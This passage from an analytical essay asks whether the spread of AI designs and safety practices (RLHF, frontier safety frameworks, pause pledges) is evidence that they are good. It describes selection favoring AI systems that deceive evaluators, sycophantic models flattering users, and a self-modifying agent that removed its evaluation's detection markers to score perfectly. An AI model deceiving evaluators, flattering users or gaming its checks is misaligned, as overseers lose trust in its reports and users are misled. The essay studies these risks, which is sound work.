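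The reply could also fail while humans are still formally in charge. Companies that each pursue sensible aims may together produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, but see no reason to expect selfish systems in particular.

AI developers may also be unable to see which traits they are selecting. A dog breeder notices when a dog bites, but an AI developer mostly sees test results, and a deceptive system could do well on the tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. They add that for natural selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

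### The Price equation

Selection changes the average merit of a population by an amount that one can calculate exactly. The formula, named after George Price, applies to any measurable trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for a population in which each system has a share x, a fitness f and some quantity z, which can stand for merit:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x*(z′ − z)

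The first term is the effect of selection. f̄ is average fitness, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more merit tend to spread faster. Selection multiplies each system's share by f/f̄, so average merit becomes the average of (f/f̄) × z. Subtracting the old average leaves the first term.

The second term is the effect of redesign. For each system, z′ is the average merit of its successors, so z′ − z is the merit that redesign adds or removes. The formula weights these changes by x*, each system's share after selection.

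Suppose three systems answer questions, and C has a trait that the others lack, a habit of flattering its users:

| System | Share before | Correct answers | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 0.8 | 40% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 1.0 | 30% |
| C (flatters users) | 20% | 50% | 1.5 | 30% |

Average fitness is 1, so each system's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness. Flattery spreads from 20% to 30% of the population, and average accuracy falls from 71% to 68%. No system has become less accurate, so the covariance between accuracy and fitness, which is −3 points, accounts for the whole decline. If developers then made every system 2 points more accurate, the average would still be 1 point lower than at the start.

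Now suppose that adopters care about accuracy, and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.5. Selection raises average accuracy from 71% to 74%. If developers also make every new version cheaper to run but 4 points less accurate, the average ends at 70%, even though selection favored the more accurate systems.

Using fitness as z gives a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Without redesign, average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness, so it can never fall. In the table, it rises from 1 to 1.07 while accuracy falls. A market's products can therefore become steadily better at spreading and worse at answering questions.

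The covariance also does not show what caused a trait to spread. If C used an unusual tokenizer, that tokenizer would spread to 30% of the population along with the flattery, even if it did not make C more popular. Any component that developers inherited from Llama could likewise have spread only because the model as a whole was successful.

Redesign can even make a worse design win. Harris describes a model from biology in which offspring differ from their parents by small random changes. A design with very high fitness can lose to a mediocre one if slight changes ruin the fitter design. For example, suppose design P has a fitness of 2, design Q has a fitness of 1, and Q tolerates changes ten times as large. If two features change at random in each generation, by about as much as P can tolerate, P's line multiplies by 0.76 per generation and Q's by 0.90. Q takes over even though its maximum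 fitness is half of P's. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Harris does not think that small random changes describe AI systems that design their successors, but such changes better describe the work of engineers who adjust a shared recipe by trial and error.

### Systems that design their successors

In Harris's own model, AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. That amount is the system's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and no lineage returns to an earlier design.

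Fitness need not rise even if humans give more resources to the designs they prefer, because they can choose only among the designs that the systems produce. Suppose there is one initial system, each system designs exactly one successor, and the fitnesses of successive designs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every generation contains a single design, so selection has no variation to act on. The first term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and redesign alone drives fitness toward zero.

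Even when there are several lines, the system that is fittest now may not have the most descendants later. A line's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its fitness across generations. A line whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an arithmetic mean of 1.25 but a geometric mean of 1, so a line with a steady fitness of 1.1 eventually outnumbers it. An observer who counted systems just after a good generation could easily expect the alternating line to grow more.

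Harris proves that average fitness converges to its reachable maximum if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a *locked* copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. A company does something similar when it keeps a proven model running while it experiments with new ones.

Locking works because it preserves every success. Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. At least 10% of the successors of unlocked systems go to locked lines, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 outgrows both the unlocked population and every locked line with a lower fitness. Over 100 generations, its size relative to a locked line at 1.9 increases about 13-fold. The same reasoning applies to any value closer to 2, so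 the population's fitness ends up arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Under a weaker safeguard, in which each system has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall forever. Harris can guarantee only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum, or 0.2 in this example.

The reachable maximum is the highest fitness that this family of systems would ever produce. It may fall well short of the fitness of the best possible design, and it measures fitness rather than merit. Harris shows that average usefulness converges to the average usefulness of systems at maximum fitness, provided usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has limits. The relationship between usefulness and fitness among ordinary systems can therefore be a poor guide to where average usefulness ends up. For example, accuracy may rise with adoption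 through most of the range and then fall among the most popular systems, if those won their users by flattery.

### Why selection can favor deception

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. In this model, a system can have any combination of the two, and its deceptiveness does not affect how well it designs capable successors. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts converge to their maximum, because total fitness is highest only when both parts are.

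If capability can contribute up to 6 units of fitness and deception up to 2, the best honest system has a fitness of 6 and the best deceptive one has 8. After ten generations of exact copying, the ratio of deceptive to honest systems has grown about 18-fold. The population becomes as capable as it can be, but its prevalent systems are also deceptive.

This weakens the first of Boudry and Friederich's two answers, because deception in the model does not require a selfish motive. A system's behavior only has to mislead evaluators in a way that earns the system more computing power, and its successors have to inherit that behavior. The second answer is not weakened, because Harris assumes that evaluators never notice the deception and never change their methods.

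It is uncertain whether changing the methods would be enough. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gave simulated models sets of beliefs, each with a true value and a test score, and let high-scoring models leave more copies. When scores had no correlation with value, the share of beliefs that were harmful but scored well rose from an expected 25% to 35%. When the correlation was perfect, no harmful belief could score well, so the share was zero from the start. Average test scores ended at about 0.4 in both cases, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told the two populations apart.

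In later simulations, deception fell substantially without a loss in scores only when Eicher combined improving evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation. These results come from one small simulation and largely follow from the correlations it assumes, but they show that selection on a test need not remove a harmful trait that the test rewards.

Harris suggests allocating resources by automated, objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people but not for exploiting flaws in the criteria. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code and keep changes that score well. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

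Harris's model does not let systems communicate, cooperate or respond to one another, or change how they design successors in response to human behavior. They also cannot merge designs or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers of open models do this constantly. The convergence results apply over an unlimited number of generations and do not estimate how long convergence would take. In practice, capability and deception may not be independent. If deceptive systems were worse at designing successors, or if evaluators cut off those they caught, selection might favor honest ones. The model shows how deception could become common but does not estimate how likely that is.

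### The circularity problem

An evolutionary argument for trusting common designs is circular if "fit" just means "common" or "spreading". Someone might argue that fit designs become common, so a common design is probably fit and therefore good. Under that definition, it is trivially true that fit designs become common, and the step from "fit" to "good" changes the meaning of "fit" from "widely copied" to "good".

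In the table, C's share rose from 20% to 30%. Dividing the second number by the first gives C a fitness of 1.5. Saying that C spread because its fitness was 1.5 only restates the increase. The Price equation does not explain the increase either, because it is an identity that holds for any set of numbers. C's spread is not evidence for an explanation that would have fitted whichever system had spread.

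The claim that fit systems spread can be tested if fitness is measured separately from the spread it is supposed to explain. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who asks how much an individual's success depends on its own features and how much on accident. Under random copying, success does not depend on those features at all. An observer could measure the accuracy, price and speed of new systems before release, predict which will spread, and compare the predictions with later adoption.

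Even a successful prediction shows only what adopters respond to. To learn about merit, the observer must measure it separately too, as researchers did when they gave popular and obscure fine-tuned models the same questions. Suppose tests divide 100 systems into a better half and a worse half, and 35 of the better systems and 15 of the worse ones later gain users. Gaining users would then be evidence of merit for another system from the same market, with a likelihood ratio of 35/15, or about 2.3. If the numbers were 25 and 25, the ratio would be 1, and gaining users would not be evidence of merit. Neither result follows from the definition of fitness, so the argument is no longer circular.

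Real-world results can also provide an independent check, but a slow one. In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, and a lineage grows fastest when the share choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. Suppose the first action succeeds 60% of the time, but a faulty evaluator rewards systems for choosing it 50% of the time. Systems that use its scores to improve themselves approach 50%, so their scores keep improving but their behavior never becomes optimal. Testing more variants only gets them to 50% faster.

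In the real environment, a rival line that chooses the first action 60% of the time grows about 2% faster per generation than lines that choose it 50% of the time. By Lo and Zhao's formula, if the rival starts as one in 10,000 of the population and the others have already settled at 50%, it needs roughly 460 generations to become half of the population. If the evaluator's target is 55%, which is closer to the real optimum, the rival's advantage shrinks to about 0.5% and it needs about 1,800 generations. A slightly inferior design can therefore remain the most common one for longer when the evaluator's error is smaller.

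## Training on human preferences as the standard safety technique

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model writes answers, people judge which are better, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones. Nearly all widely used chatbots have gone through some form of it. Developers present RLHF both as a way to make a model useful and as a safety technique. Its prevalence could be evidence of either, but it is much stronger evidence of usefulness than of safety.

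### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The procedure had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
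2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, r.
3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

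A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, training the reward model reduces

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r₁ is the score of the answer that the contractor preferred. The value σ(r₁ − r₂) is the probability that the reward model gives to the contractor's choice, so a lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

The third step then maximizes the average value of

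r − β × log(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the language model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term is a penalty for moving too far from the demonstrations. Without it, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

The best possible trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a blunt answer or a flattering one, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. Its score r is then higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the fully trained model gives the flattering answer about 7.4 times as often as the blunt one, or 88% of the time.

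### Newer versions

*Direct preference optimization*, a popular variant, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the relationship above to express an answer's score as β × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. Other variants use a language model for some of the judging, or base rewards on software checks of answers to mathematical and programming questions.

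According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI first trains a model on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with rewards for being correct, helpful and safe, for following OpenAI's published rules on model behavior, and for pleasing users. Two developers who both use RLHF may therefore reward quite different things, so the number of developers who use it is not evidence for any particular mix of rewards.

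### What InstructGPT improved

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. The effects on safety were less consistent:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' preference, both models at 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85% of the time |
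| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | About twice as often |
| Invented information in tasks such as summarization | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| Toxic text when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Bias on two benchmarks | No significant improvement |

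Truthfulness improved at larger sizes, but the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The toxicity results suggest that training mainly made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. They prioritized helpfulness during training and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

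The comparisons also do not seem to have reduced toxicity beyond what the demonstrations achieved. The least toxic model had learned only from demonstrations. It also got the lowest preference ratings, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect it may have written very short or broken answers.

### Why it would have spread anyway

RLHF was useful and required little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. At first the procedure lowered scores on some ordinary language tests, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. They warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

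A company that wanted to sell a chatbot had good reason to use RLHF whether or not it made the product safer. Suppose a developer adopts a useful technique with probability 0.95 if it also improves safety and 0.9 if it does not, but adopts a useless one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio from one adoption is about 1.06 for a safety benefit and at least 4.5 for usefulness. If ten developers decide independently and all adopt the technique, the ratios are about 1.7 for safety and over 3 million for usefulness.

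These probabilities are only illustrative. But if a developer would have adopted RLHF for commercial reasons alone, its adoption adds almost nothing to the evidence that RLHF is safe, so evidence about safety has to come from tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how user approval can support a change that makes a model worse. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

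Users' reactions had counted in favor of the update twice. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. Before release, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The company's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

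The trial with users was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, the training and the trial are wrong in the same direction, as happens when developers all test on one misleading benchmark. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which did not fully reflect how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

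The thumbs ratings were probably not the only cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the problem came from a particular mix of rewards, and a different mix had worked better.

### How people rate flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that sycophancy was common well beyond that update. They tested 11 models, which their 2025 preprint of the same title lists as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

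The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

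Cheng and colleagues report that, across their data, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero cannot be calculated.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. Some of the results were:

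| Effect of the sycophantic replies | First written experiment | Second written experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first written experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Making the tone warm or neutral, or telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI system, did not significantly change how the replies affected their judgment.

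The experiments compared flattery with disapproval, not with balanced advice. In the live chat, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned. They had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right. The written disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong.

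Ratings like these would still train a reward model to score flattery highly. Cheng and colleagues think training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but their experiments did not test this.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Several popular measures of safety mostly track general ability, which is another reason to doubt that RLHF's success shows a safety benefit. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues first gave a set of chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, using a weighted sum chosen to vary as much as possible across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

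They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the more capable models were always safer, −1 means they were always less safe, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
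| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Arena | People's votes between anonymous answers | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

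Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so MT-Bench and Arena, which measure how much people like a model's answers, behave much like capability tests. A company could train a larger model, score higher on such benchmarks and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

A safety benchmark still has value when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for people who rely on it, even if the improvement came from making the model larger. But in that case, the improvement would have happened without any special safety technique.

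InstructGPT's results partly fit this pattern. Its clearest gains were in human preference and truthfulness, which are both closely tied to capability. It did not improve on CrowS-Pairs, a bias benchmark that is not closely tied to capability. However, InstructGPT was made from GPT-3, so its gain in truthfulness cannot be due to a larger model.

Ren and colleagues also found that sycophancy rose with capability among base models, which had received no chat training. The correlation was almost the same as for chat models. Preference training may make sycophancy worse, but it does not seem to be the only cause.

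### Later tests

User votes appear to track safety much less closely than capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models are to behaving dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, then compared the results with Arena ratings. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was only about 0.10, so popularity with voters would explain about 1% of the differences in safety.

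Evidence from newer models is mixed on whether safety rises with capability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that more capable models were generally safer, though capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

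*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such results can depend on which models researchers include. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with a measure of safety from misaligned behavior. With 19 more models, the correlation was −0.16, although the margin of error still included −0.44. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.34 among 41 models, whereas Ren and colleagues found negative correlations on three jailbreak tests. This difference may be because developers have become better at protecting their most capable models, but the two studies also used different tests.

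A score that combines planning ability with safety can make larger models seem safer. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separately tested whether models could write workable plans for robots and whether they showed awareness of danger. Between Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, but the safety measure rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two gives an expected rate of safe, workable plans of about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one, with most of the increase coming from better planning.

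Safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability usually ranked models similarly. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often did not, even when they supposedly measured the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' data that were not tied to capability correlated very weakly with each other. The three jailbreak tests were the clear exception.

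*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found, using 134 models, that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate traits. One of these, how strictly a model refuses requests, was almost unrelated to the trait that TruthfulQA measured. A developer could therefore use preference training to make a model refuse more without making it more truthful. Wide adoption doesn't support a label as broad as "safety technique", since preference training may work for one kind of safety and not another.

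### Evidence that preference training reduces harm

The weak correlations do not show that RLHF fails to reduce harm, because nearly all the chat models in these studies have had some preference training, and comparing them does not show how they would behave without it. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, invented information about half as often as GPT-3 and was less toxic when told to be respectful.

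Training aimed directly at safety seems to achieve more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that such training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than a general rise in capability would predict. The finding covers safety-focused fine-tuning in general, not preference training alone. Refusals also seem to have improved. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, while *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that 11 of 22 models refused every request on one benchmark from 2023.

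But the same training can make other properties worse. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had an average calibration error 11.5% higher than base models, meaning that their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Commercial and safety merit also arguably overlap, so a technique that spread because it sold products would still have made them safer. Companies do not want a chatbot that insults customers or invents facts, and contractors rated InstructGPT's answers as more suitable for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. Customers also discourage crude safety measures. In the study of 134 models, those that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, which makes a product annoying to use. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to count helpfulness as part of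 a safe answer, rather than treating refusal alone as safety.

This argument is convincing for harms that users notice and dislike. Feedback after the release of the GPT-4o update helped OpenAI recognize the problem within days, even though earlier feedback had supported the update. The argument is much weaker when the user enjoys the harmful behavior, as with flattery, or when the harm falls on someone else. A person who wants help with a fraud will give a higher rating to a model that provides it, and the ratings will not include the victim's view.

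## Safety frameworks and common practice among AI developers

RLHF makes a chatbot easier to sell, which is reason enough to adopt it. Many other safety practices cost money or delay a release, so their spread might seem better evidence that they work. The main example is the *frontier safety framework*, a document in which a developer explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

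### What a framework contains

A framework starts from *threat models*, which are plausible ways an AI system could cause severe harm. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each threat, the developer usually sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. In 2025, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

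The developer then runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached a threshold. If it has, the developer must add safeguards, such as better security against theft of the model's parameters or filters that block dangerous answers. Governance rules specify who makes these decisions, who checks them and how the framework can change.

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks include each of nine elements:

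| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the parameters against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

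The rarest element is an important one. An evaluation that underestimates a model will not trigger the protections that depend on it.

Two frameworks can share an element and still lead to opposite decisions. In its table, METR lists both OpenAI and Meta as having capability thresholds. For its "High" threshold for biological risk, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would *uniquely* make an attack possible. If a rival's model already offered the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Meta's.

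### How many developers have one

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) covered only three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Whether twelve is a large number depends on how many companies it is compared with. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By METR's count, at least eight of those twenty had not published one by December 2025.

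The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine leading AI developers. Five had published safety frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none, and the index recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

The five companies got grades for the quality of their frameworks ranging from B- (Anthropic) down to D (xAI). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no published framework, got D-, only one step below xAI. The index found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. These grades average the opinions of seven experts and do not measure accidents prevented, but they suggest that the existence of a framework is weak evidence of its quality. Australia's Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) also warns that implementation can be mixed.

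### Why adoption is weak evidence

Developers can see how a new optimizer affects the loss during the next training run, but they may never learn whether a safety framework prevented anything, because the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare.

Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a framework, if it works, halves this. Twelve developers with frameworks then go two years without a catastrophe. The probability of that record is

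- if frameworks work, 0.995²⁴ ≈ 89%
- if they do not, 0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.13. The twelve developers would need a clean record of about 38 years to reach a ratio of 10 to 1. Small failures and near misses happen more often, so developers could learn faster if they reported these to one another.

The twelve developers also did not arrive at the idea independently. Anthropic hoped its policy would encourage others to write their own, and it credits the policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026).

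In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way such practices spread. He recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few recruits had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good but warns that applicants may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. Even sincere praise doesn't show that a practice prevents harm, only that it attracts engineers.

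Some developers now also adopt safety frameworks because the law requires it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. Once a law requires a framework, a developer will have one whether or not it works, so its adoption has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The legislators may have had good evidence that frameworks work, but Anthropic notes that the voluntary frameworks helped to inform such laws. Joint promises have a similar effect. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

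Developers that hire the same outside supplier for their tests can also share its errors. This is serious because models breached other companies during testing in 2026.

### Tests of two common elements

Some safeguards can be tested without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around a Claude model's training succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. This is a controlled comparison, like an ablation of an architecture, although Anthropic was testing its own safeguard.

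People paid to find weaknesses test a system harder than a fixed set of prompts does. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat its biological-weapons classifiers. It also built an automated system to search for weaknesses, aiming to match or exceed what the outsiders found in total. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal, by its own assessment. Better searching helps the company repair its classifiers, but it does not show how many weaknesses remain. Blocking an answer also does not stop an attacker who can get the same help from another model.

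The evidence for evaluations is weaker. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings researchers tested. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic criticized the use of single prompts and refusal rates in a November 2026 paper, because a model may behave well at first and give dangerous help later in a conversation.

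Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies finished.

An evaluation can show that a model is able to carry out a dangerous task, but a model may fail at the task, and so pass the evaluation, because the test was poor. The wide use of evaluations is therefore little evidence that a model that passes them is safe.

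### Anthropic's pause pledge

A safety practice can also become less common without any test showing that it failed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as the policy's most significant update yet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

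- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk. It will then delay until it matches their overall level of protection.

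Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who, speaking to TIME, questioned unilateral commitments when competitors are "blazing ahead".

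None of this shows that pausing fails to prevent harm, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But its argument does bear on the merit of pausing in one respect, because the value of a pause may depend on how many developers join it. Suppose five developers together create a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one stops, its customers and staff move to the other four and the risk stays at 10%. If all five stop until they have better safeguards, the risk falls to 2%. Each developer may refuse to stop alone even if all would prefer a joint pause. The rarity of the pledge would then be no evidence against a joint pause, just as the survival of Britain's small coal wagons was no evidence against larger ones.

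Critics replied that the old pledge had been valuable because it was unconditional. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

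Developers may copy one another in withdrawing safety commitments, as they did in adopting safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, with some citing competitors. Those four are half of the eight companies that METR had counted as having conditions for halting development.

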